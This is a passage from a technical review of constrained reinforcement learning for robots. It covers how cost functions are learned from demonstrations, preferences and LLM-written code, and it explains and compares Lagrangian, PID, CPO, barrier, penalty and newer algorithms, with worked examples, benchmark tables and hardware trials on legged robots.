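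The results were similarly mixed when the method learned from recorded human driving on German motorways. It learned sensible minimum distances to other cars and to the edge of the road, and in simulation these rules led to fewer collisions than a hand-designed reward that penalised collisions. But the rules also forbid any speed below 20.67 m/s, about 74 km/h, presumably because the recorded traffic flowed freely. A car trained on that cost would be penalised for braking behind a queue. Another rule, which Baert and colleagues themselves call debatable, pushes the car into the left lane when the traffic there is far away.

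### Which run was safer?

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task well. Judging is easier, so Li and colleagues learn the cost from comparisons. For each pair of runs, the annotator says which is preferable and marks each run as safe or unsafe. The method learns a cost for each step, and the discounted sum over a run $\tau$ is $\hat C(\tau)$. It fits these costs to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

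$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two runs have learned costs of 1 and 3, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 88 per cent of the time. The model treats each safe or unsafe mark as a comparison with an imaginary run that lies exactly at the limit and has a learned cost of 0. A run with a negative cost is therefore probably safe. Nobody has to choose the limit $d$ explicitly, because people set it implicitly when they mark runs as safe or unsafe.

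But a constraint on expected cost needs more than a correct ranking. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 15 and one has a cost of 100, with a limit of 20. The average is 23.5, so the policy breaks its constraint. Now suppose the learned cost is −0.3 for each of the nine runs and 2 for the tenth, with zero as the limit. Every run is ranked and classified correctly, but the learned average is −0.07, so training would accept the policy. True costs are often concentrated in a few runs like this, because one collision tends to leave a robot where it will soon have another.

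Li and colleagues address this with what they call a dead zone. When the annotator marks a run as unsafe, the fitting procedure pushes its cost above a margin $\delta$ instead of above 0, by replacing $\sigma(\hat C)$ with $\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$ in the loss. If that raises the tenth run's cost from 2 to 3, the learned average becomes +0.03 and training rejects the policy. They prove that the dead zone raises the costs of unsafe runs. The proof doesn't establish how much higher the costs should be, which depends on $\delta$.

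The tests covered six simulated robot tasks. The table shows results for the three navigation tasks, in which each collision adds a cost of 1 and a run lasts 1,000 steps. The first column of results is for a policy trained on the true cost. RLSF is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each step.

| Task and limit | True cost known | With dead zone | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
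| Goal, limit 20: cost | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| Goal: reward | 23.50 | 23.41 | 24.26 | 5.78 |
| Push, limit 35: cost | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Push: reward | 4.77 | 3.20 | 4.09 | 1.07 |
| Button, limit 40: cost | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |
| Button: reward | 8.96 | 8.73 | 9.01 | −2.01 |

With the dead zone, the average cost stayed below the limit in all six tasks. In Button, the standard model correctly classified 82 per cent of runs as safe or unsafe, against 80 per cent for the model with the dead zone, but the policy trained with the standard model still exceeded the limit by a quarter. This suggests that accuracy on labels is a poor test of a learned cost. The dead zone can also lower reward. In Walker2d, a task with a simulated two-legged walker, the standard model also met the limit and earned more reward.

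A program, not a person, compared these robot runs, using the true costs to answer up to 20,000 queries per task. At ten seconds per query, that many would take a person about 56 hours. In Goal, the cost was 27.46 with a $\delta$ of 0.1 and 18.50 with a $\delta$ of 1, but making that comparison requires knowing the true cost. Li and colleagues do adjust $\delta$ during policy training, using the share of new runs labeled unsafe.

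People also make mistakes. When Li and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the preference labels in Goal, the distribution of their learned costs was still closer to that of the true costs than the standard model's was. At 30 per cent, this advantage disappeared. They measured only the costs in this test, not how often the resulting policies collided. Random errors are probably easier to correct than shared ones, because they average out with more labels. If every annotator overlooks the same hazard, such as a motor overheating out of sight, more comparisons won't reveal it.

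### Code from a written description

Sometimes people can state the danger in a sentence but have almost no data on it. For example, an operator who records a robot's movements will usually stop it just before it hits something, so the recordings contain only safe steps, including some from which a crash was already unavoidable. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to write the missing cost as a short Python function that returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Their prompt describes the constraint and the meaning of each number the robot observes. They also tell the language model to be "a little more conservative" than the description, so that near misses count as unsafe too.

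The function must then flag all the recorded unsafe samples it is tested on (up to 100) and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe ones. If it fails, the language model receives the percentage and tries again, up to ten times. If no attempt passes, the method keeps the best candidate.

In one task, the robot must not come within 0.3 m of a hazard or touch a pillar. The language model's first function used 0.3 m for hazards and 0.45 m for pillars, and flagged 2 per cent of the safe samples. The next used 0.6 and 0.75 m and flagged 40 per cent. The final function used 0.45 and 0.6 m. These margins depend on the recordings as well as on the hazard. If a timid operator had kept the robot far from everything, the same test would have led to larger margins.

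The unsafe samples exposed an error that a careful reader of the code could easily have missed. A function with a threshold 5 per cent below Walker2d's speed limit of 2.3415 caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10 per cent margin caught 99. The code matched the description, but the robot observes its speed at the end of each step, which can differ from its speed during the step. The language model widened the margin to 15 per cent. Even a perfect score on 100 samples is modest evidence, because a function that misses 3 per cent of unsafe states would still pass about one time in twenty, and more often if several attempts are allowed on the same samples.

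Xue and colleagues use the accepted function to label simulated continuations of the recorded steps, then train a cost critic on these labels to learn which states lead to a violation. They added this procedure, called PROCO, to three existing methods that train policies from recordings, and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. A cost of 1 in the table corresponds to a total cost of 10 in a run. They count this as safe, although the problem they set out to solve allows no violations.

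| Training method | Average cost, without and with PROCO | Average reward, without and with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17, without and with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |

The policies became much safer but lost between half and three quarters of their reward. Several of the safe policies scored about 0, which on this scale is the reward of the worst recorded run, so some of the safety comes from robots that achieve almost nothing. In Walker2d, CAPS and LSPC met the safety standard without PROCO but failed it with PROCO. Xue and colleagues prove that their procedure can't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger, so these failures must have another cause.

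The test and its feedback mattered about as much as the prompt's request for caution. With FISOR, removing the first raised the average cost from 0.60 to 1.45, and removing the second raised it to 1.51. Replacing OpenAI's o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed the cost, while using DeepSeek R1 raised it to 0.97. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the function and refine it against the same data. Since the functions are a few lines of thresholds, the test may well be the more valuable part of the method.

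### When the danger depends on what things are

Some constraints depend on what the objects in a scene are and what state they are in. A robot that tidies a desk shouldn't carry a full mug over a laptop, though it may carry an empty mug over the laptop or a full one over a tray. If the robot's observations include the labels "contains liquid" and "electronic", the cost function takes three lines of code. If they include only positions, no method in this section can learn the rule. The learner couldn't distinguish a run with a full mug from a run with the same movements and an empty mug, so it would have to assign both the same cost, whatever feedback people gave. Demonstrations would at best produce a ban on carrying any mug over the laptop.

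Xue and colleagues note that their method requires the robot to observe, or infer from its observations, every quantity in the description. A vision system could supply the labels, but then its mistakes become mistakes in the constraint. If it classifies a full mug as empty, the cost is 0 and the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard.

One could instead show each camera image to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask whether the scene is safe. Xue and colleagues consider such models currently too inaccurate to produce costs directly from images, and too slow to query for every sample. In one of their tasks, simulating 500,000 steps and labelling them with the written cost function took about two minutes. Labelling that many images with a vision-language model would take almost six days at one second per image.

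## How does constrained policy optimisation work?

Once the costs and their limits are set, a training algorithm has to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the costs within their limits. For a small problem whose probabilities are all known, a standard linear program can do this. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the program solves for how often the robot takes each action in each state, since total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. A walking robot has too many states to list, and nobody knows its probabilities exactly, so roboticists adjust the weights of a neural network a little at a time. Their algorithms differ mainly in how they keep those adjustments from pushing the cost over the limit.

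### The Lagrangian method

The most common method combines reward and cost in a single objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on cost that can't be negative. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot, usually in simulation, carries out a batch of runs with its current policy.
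2. Two neural networks learn from these runs. The reward critic estimates the future reward from each state, and the cost critic estimates the future cost.
3. For each action in the batch, the algorithm uses the critics to estimate two *advantages*: how much more reward, and how much more cost, the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It makes the action more likely if the reward advantage is greater than $\lambda$ times the cost advantage, and less likely if it is smaller.
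4. The multiplier changes in proportion to the excess cost: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The arm can move fast, for a reward of 10 and a 0.20 chance of contact, or slowly, for a reward of 6 and a 0.02 chance. If it currently chooses each speed half the time, its average reward is 8 and its average chance of contact is 0.11. Relative to these averages, moving fast has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.09. With a multiplier of 10, the combined advantage is $2-0.9=1.1$, so the policy step makes fast movement more likely. With a multiplier of 30, the combined advantage is $2-2.7=-0.7$, so the step makes fast movement less likely.

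A single critic could estimate reward minus cost weighted by the multiplier $\lambda$, but its estimates would be out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore trains separate critics for reward and cost. It also divides the objective by $1+\lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause large, destabilising changes to the policy.

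Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the price of a constraint. For the arm, the right multiplier is about 22.2, the weight at which the two speeds tie. Raising the limit by 0.01 contacts per run would therefore let the best policy earn about 0.22 more reward. After training, an engineer can use the multiplier to see how much each limit reduces the task reward.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

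Suppose the arm always chooses the better speed for the current multiplier, which starts at 0 and has a step size of 50. The limit is 0.10 contacts per run. A round of fast movement raises the multiplier by $50\times(0.20-0.10)=5$, and a round of slow movement lowers it by $50\times(0.10-0.02)=4$. The arm moves fast while the multiplier climbs through 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. After that, the same nine rounds repeat forever:

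| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 25 | 21 | 26 | 22 | 27 | 23 | 19 | 24 | 20 |
| Speed | slow | fast | slow | fast | slow | slow | fast | slow | fast |

The arm moves fast in 4 rounds out of 9, which is exactly the share that the optimal policy requires, because the multiplier returns to its starting value and its increases of 5 must therefore cancel its decreases of 4. But no single policy in the cycle is optimal. If an engineer stops training in round 4, the finished arm always moves fast and makes contact at twice the permitted rate. If the engineer stops one round later, the arm always moves slowly.

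A smaller step size doesn't solve this. With a step size of 5, the multiplier eventually stays between 21.8 and 22.7, but the arm still alternates between the two speeds. It also moves fast for the first 45 rounds instead of the first 5, because the multiplier takes longer to rise.

Neural networks change more gradually than this arm, but they show similar behaviour. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a simulated four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350. It then learned to run, and its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could increase enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) also reports that the Lagrangian method often violates constraints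 during training, because the current multiplier may be too low even when the final one would be right.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation by treating training as a control problem. The multiplier adds up how far the cost has been over the limit, which engineers call integral control, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling. The multiplier peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, and this pushes the cost well below the limit. The same delay then lets the cost rise back above it.

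Thermostats and motor controllers often avoid such swings with *PID control*, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

- $\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess in round $k$. It makes the penalty respond at once.
- $I_k$ is the running sum of excesses, which can't fall below zero. On its own, it gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.
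- $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. It raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, possibly before it reaches the limit.
- $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are the strengths, or gains, of the three terms.

Suppose the arm adjusts its policy gradually, changing its probability $p$ of moving fast in each round by 0.05 times the advantage of fast over slow movement. This advantage is $4-0.18\lambda$. If $p$ starts 0.1 above the ideal value of 4/9 and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 22.2, then with only the integral term, at a gain of 50, $p$ swings between about 0.34 and 0.55 indefinitely. Adding a proportional term with a gain of 200 brings $p$ to within 0.003 of 4/9 after 20 rounds. The arm then has a single policy that mixes the two speeds and meets the limit almost exactly.

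The proportional term works here by adding damping. Stooke and colleagues show that without it, all the damping comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. Both are straight lines for this arm, so it would have no damping without the proportional term. But no choice of gains helps the arm in the table, because it always picks the better speed and never mixes the two.

Stooke and colleagues tested the ordinary method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks released in 2019, and saw oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly in most tasks. On tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high. Raising the integral gain alone also removed the oscillation, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot.

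However, the gains depend on the units of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the gains must be too. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. With that change, training in one task looked nearly the same when rewards varied by a factor of 100.

Other researchers have found less benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, PID lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72, but the cost exceeded in only 1 per cent of runs rose from 64 to 83. All these comparisons were in simulation.

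### What the duality theorem assures

Behind the Lagrangian method is a theorem that Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). For each multiplier, let a policy maximise $L$, and then choose the multiplier that makes this maximum as small as possible. The result equals the best reward that any policy can earn within the limits:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi,\lambda)\;=\;\max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)\le d}J(\pi).$$

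$L$ is $10-0.1\lambda$ if the arm moves fast and $6+0.08\lambda$ if it moves slowly. The larger of the two is smallest at $\lambda\approx22.2$, where both equal 7.78. The optimal policy's expected reward is also 7.78.

The theorem is surprising because constrained reinforcement learning isn't convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap between the two sides. The proof uses the curve of the best achievable reward against the limit. This curve bends downwards or stays straight because a robot can always mix a cautious policy with a bold one. For the arm, it is a straight line from a reward of 6 at a limit of 0.02 to 10 at a limit of 0.20.

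Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude from the theorem that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers. But the right multiplier may not be enough, since all the arm's policies tie when the multiplier is 22.2. The theorem guarantees the right value but doesn't determine which of the tied policies meets the limit.

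The theorem also assumes *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to satisfy every limit with room to spare. The slow arm does, since its cost of 0.02 is below the limit of 0.10. But no policy can do this when costs are never negative and the limit is zero, as when a robot must never breach its separation distance from a person. Each violation then raises the multiplier permanently, because the excess is never below zero.

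Finally, the theorem concerns the best of all possible policies, but a neural network of a given size can represent only some of them. The theorem also does not show whether training will find the best policy, or how often the robot will break its limits before then.

### Getting one good policy

The difference between a good average and a good final policy matters because a robot runs only one policy at a time, as *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out. One could store every policy from training and choose among them at random, but that takes memory, and some of the policies may be unsafe.

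Their remedy adds two small terms to the objective. The first rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, so that each multiplier has a single best response, a specific mixture, instead of several tied ones. The second pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero each round, which damps its swings. On an artificial test problem, the final policies were stable with these terms and oscillated more without them.

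The pull on the multiplier also changes where training settles. If the pull has strength $\tau$, the multiplier stops changing only when the excess cost equals $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau=0.001$, the arm would settle at about 0.122 contacts per run instead of 0.10, and with $\tau=0.0001$, at 0.102. An engineer can offset this excess with a slightly stricter limit or reduce it with a smaller $\tau$, but a smaller $\tau$ also provides less damping.

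Tran and colleagues prove that the final policy gets as close to the optimum as one likes, given enough practice runs. For problems small enough to list every state, halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the number of runs by about 64, compared with about 16,000 in an earlier analysis. Even the improved bound is far too large to be a useful guide to how long a robot should train.

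### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, searches in each round for a policy close to the current one that should already meet the limit. It computes a new multiplier each time, whereas the Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one round to the next and corrects it after a violation.

"Close" means inside a *trust region*. The algorithm measures how differently two policies choose their actions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as they diverge. Averaged over the states that the robot visits, it must not exceed a step size $\delta$. Within this region, CPO approximates the reward and cost by straight lines. If $\theta_k$ contains the network's current weights and $\theta$ the new ones, each update solves

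$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

- $g$ is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and $b$ is the same for the cost.
- $c=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess. It is negative if the policy is within its limit.
- $H$ is a matrix that converts a change in weights into an approximate KL divergence.

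The first condition is the linearised constraint, which requires the current excess over the cost limit plus the predicted change in cost to be at most zero. CPO then tests the proposed update against the data and shortens the step if the estimated cost is still above the limit.

Suppose the arm starts by moving fast in 10 per cent of runs, and $\delta=0.01$. The first update can raise this share to about 14 per cent. The seventh raises it to 4/9, where it stops because any further increase would break the constraint. CPO finds the single mixed policy that the Lagrangian method missed, without exceeding the limit along the way.

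If the arm starts by moving fast in 90 per cent of runs, no policy inside the trust region meets the limit. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows. Getting back to 4/9 takes seven recovery steps and one ordinary update, and the arm exceeds its limit until the last of them.

### How strong is CPO's guarantee?

The arm makes only one choice per run, so its cost really is a straight line in $p$. For a robot that acts many times, a change of policy also changes which states it reaches later, and the linear prediction can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the update satisfies the trust region and the predicted cost constraint, then

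$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In each state, the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage, measured against the old policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of that average over all states.

The bound follows in two steps. A general result in the paper limits the error in the predicted cost to at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up costs over the run, and the other from the effect of early changes on later states. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits this average difference to at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Substituting this limit into the first result gives the formula.

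For $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times1}{0.01^2}\approx1{,}400.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of a run can't exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The bound permits an excess fourteen times larger than this maximum, so it guarantees nothing. Limiting the excess to 10 would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-7}$, roughly 20,000 times smaller, and training would take far smaller steps. The bound also doesn't apply after a recovery step, because that update doesn't satisfy the predicted constraint.

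Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a strict guarantee would be too small to be practical, so the case for CPO relies on experiments. They trained three simulated robots (a point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid) to run in circles while avoiding unsafe areas, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

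In most of these tests, CPO also had a safety margin because it constrained the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Without the estimate, the cost still stayed near the limit but exceeded it a little more.

### Barriers and penalties

Some algorithms build the limit into the objective and do without a multiplier. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), from 2019, adds a logarithmic barrier, which falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit:

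$$J(\pi)+\frac1t\,\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

The number $t$ sets how sharp the barrier is. With $t=10$, the best policy for the arm moves fast in 42 per cent of runs and earns 7.68, slightly less than the optimum of 7.78. With $t=100$, it earns 7.77. Unlike a fixed penalty on each contact, the barrier gives a single mixture, which is always inside the limit.

But the logarithm is undefined when the cost is over the limit, so training needs a safe starting policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that noisy cost estimates cause the same problem. An estimate of the arm's contact rate from 100 runs typically misses the true rate by about 0.03. With $t=10$, the best policy's true rate is only 0.0045 below the limit, so its estimated rate will often be above the limit.

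Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), from 2022, charges only for the excess:

$$J(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

This penalty makes the arm choose the right mixture for any weight $\kappa$ above 22.2, which no fixed penalty on *every* contact can do. Below the limit, the arm gains 4 points of reward for each unit increase in $p$. Above the limit, it loses 1.4 points per unit with $\kappa=30$, so its best choice is exactly at the limit. With $\kappa=20$, it still gains 0.4 points per unit above the limit, so it always moves fast.

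The designer must therefore choose a large enough $\kappa$ without knowing the threshold. But large penalties magnify errors in the estimated direction of each update, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note in *CSPO*.

### From Safety Gym to the methods of 2026

Safety Gym gave researchers a common set of tests. Its robots, which range from a simple point to the four-legged Doggo, navigate among randomly placed hazards that add to the cost but do not necessarily block the way. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared algorithms on these tasks and, according to Stooke and colleagues, found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Achiam had led the work on CPO, so the comparison was unlikely to be biased against it. The result helped turn attention back to Lagrangian methods, which are easier to program and need less computation.

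Belouadah and colleagues' *CSPO*, short for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary correction while the policy is over its limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ J_c-d)}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert^2}.$$

The denominator measures how steeply the cost changes as the network's weights change. If the cost is steep, a small adjustment will bring it back to the limit, and a strong correction would overshoot. If it is nearly flat, the weights must change more. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove in one update. The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

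For the arm at $p=0.6$, the excess is 0.028 contacts per run and the slope is 0.18, so $p$ must fall by $0.028/0.18\approx0.156$ to reach the limit. With $\alpha=0.3$, the correction alone would reduce $p$ by 0.047. But the reward also pushes $p$ up, and the proof guarantees a fall in the excess only when the excess is above a threshold. For the arm, this threshold is $4\times0.18/0.3=2.4$ contacts per run, but the excess can never be more than 0.10. Dividing all rewards by 100 would lower the threshold to 0.024. The proof leaves out the ordinary multiplier, which also helps reduce the excess, so CSPO may do better than this, but the strength of the correction still depends on the units of the reward.

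Belouadah and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 in each. The first five tasks limit a robot's speed, and the other four involve navigation. Each cell shows the reward, then the cost.

| Task | CSPO | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,124 / 26.6 |
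| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,270 / 30.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 1,826 / 23.8 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 186 / 27.1 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 / 4.8 | 64.3 / 30.5 | 67.1 / 24.7 | 45.3 / 25.6 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 1.13 / 34.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.11 / 24.0 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 27.41 / 27.1 |
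| PointButton | 10.15 / 24.4 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 7.92 / 28.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.79 / 23.7 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 23.35 / 27.5 |

CSPO was the only method in the table to stay within the cost limit in all nine tasks. IPO exceeded the limit in eight, even though its barrier is meant to keep the policy within it. CPO, which Belouadah and colleagues also tested, exceeded it in three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 33.3 in CarButton. On Hopper, P3O stayed within the limit with a cost of 24.4, but its reward of 1,255 was well below CSPO's.

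The gains in reward are less consistent. On HalfCheetah, PID control earned 39 per cent more reward than CSPO and also stayed within the limit. On Swimmer, CSPO's reward was uncertain by 56 points either way, more than its lead over any other method. On PointGoal, its reward was only 3 per cent higher than that of APPO, an earlier method whose similar correction doesn't adjust for steepness.

The settings may also have favoured the new method. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for navigation, but they list only one group of settings for each rival. PID control did well in most of the speed tasks but earned less than a third of the ordinary method's reward in PointGoal, where Stooke and colleagues had found it helpful. Unsuitable PID gains could explain this.

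The costs in the table are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the values. An average below 25 therefore doesn't establish that the final policy meets the limit, just as the arm's average of 0.10 included policies at 0.20. Belouadah and colleagues also measure how often training exceeds the limit and how long it takes to recover. On Humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 rounds to recover where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep, because it is designed to take gentler steps there. The researchers warn that the correction becomes less reliable when costs are sparse or jump suddenly, as a count of collisions does.

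*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also aims to improve the policy gradually instead of forcing it to meet its limit in one step. The algorithm first finds better action choices without restricting them to what a neural network can represent. This intermediate solution is guaranteed to move closer to the set of policies that meet the limits. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate this solution. For an arm with 0.20 contacts per run and a limit of 0.10, one step might aim for 0.15 and the next for 0.125.

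Mattick and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable early on, when the policy has not yet learned where the limits are. They prove that this class of methods converges to the safe set, and report that even their simplest version matches or beats highly tuned competing methods. The robot keeps more of each improvement when the network imitates the intermediate solution more closely. If the solution would result in 0.15 contacts and the network's imitation results in 0.17, the arm gets 0.03 closer to its limit instead of 0.05.

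## What has constrained training achieved on real robots?

The algorithms in the previous section were compared in simulation. Engineers usually copy the trained policy to the robot unchanged, so a hardware trial tests both the algorithm and the simulator. If the robot exceeds a torque limit, either training failed to enforce the limit or the simulator predicted the wrong torques.

Most of the evidence comes from walking robots. Lee, Schroth and colleagues compared constrained algorithms for legged robots in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (2023). They concluded that physical constraints helped policies transfer from simulation and reduced operational errors on the robots, and that separating constraints from rewards made training simpler. The later conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal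 Locomotion* (2024), evaluates five algorithms.

*Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025) describes training ANYmal, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, to play badminton. A fuse limits the arm's current to 8 A, so a swing that draws too much could cut the power. The researchers estimated the current from each motor's torque and speed, and constrained it during training with N-P3O, a variant of the penalty method P3O. The resulting policy never exceeded the limit on the real robot. A baseline policy did, despite penalties for excess current. For motor torque and speed, where exceeding a limit causes wear instead of immediate failure, the researchers used ordinary penalties. Both came close to their limits in the test but stayed within them.

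### Constraints as Terminations

Many constrained algorithms need an extra critic, or a separate weight to tune, for each constraint. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid the extra critics. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, scales down all future reward whenever the robot violates a constraint. The reduction at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{c_{i,t}^{+}}{c_i^{\max}}\Big),$$

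and the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\Big)\,r_t\Big].$$

- $c_{i,t}^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint $i$ at step $t$, or 0 if it doesn't.
- $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation of that constraint in recent batches of training data.
- $p_i^{\max}$, between 0 and 1, is the largest reduction that the constraint can cause.

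The name comes from reading $\delta_t$ as the probability that the run ends at step $t$, with no reward afterwards. The simulation itself continues, so the robot can still learn to recover from a violation.

Suppose a motor with a torque limit of 3 N·m applies 3.5 N·m, the largest recent excess is 1 N·m, and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta_t=0.25\times0.5=0.125$, and all reward from that step onwards shrinks by 12.5 per cent. If the excess lasts for ten steps, a fifth of a second on a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, only 26 per cent of the later reward remains. As the policy improves, the largest recent excess shrinks. Once it reaches 0.5 N·m, the same violation reduces the reward by the full 25 per cent per step, so the policy still has a strong incentive to remove small violations.

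The method takes only a few extra lines of code, but unlike a CMDP, it doesn't let an engineer set a limit on violations, such as 1 per cent of steps. The engineer chooses $p^{\max}$, trains the policy and counts the violations afterwards. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that the best policy will accept some violations if they bring in more reward than they lose.

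Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for hard constraints, which the robot should never violate, such as not hitting the ground with its body or knees. For soft constraints, they raise $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Under this formula, violating a hard constraint by half the recent maximum removes only half of the later reward, although Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues write that any hard violation removes all of it.

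### Solo-12 on an obstacle course

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motor torque should stay below 3 N·m. They trained its policy in simulation under more than 60 constraints, in about ten hours on one graphics processor. Some constraints protect the hardware by limiting torque, joint speed and the force of each footstep. Others set a style of walking, for example by keeping the body level and the hips near their normal angle. The style constraints apply only on flat ground, because the robot has to tilt its body to climb.

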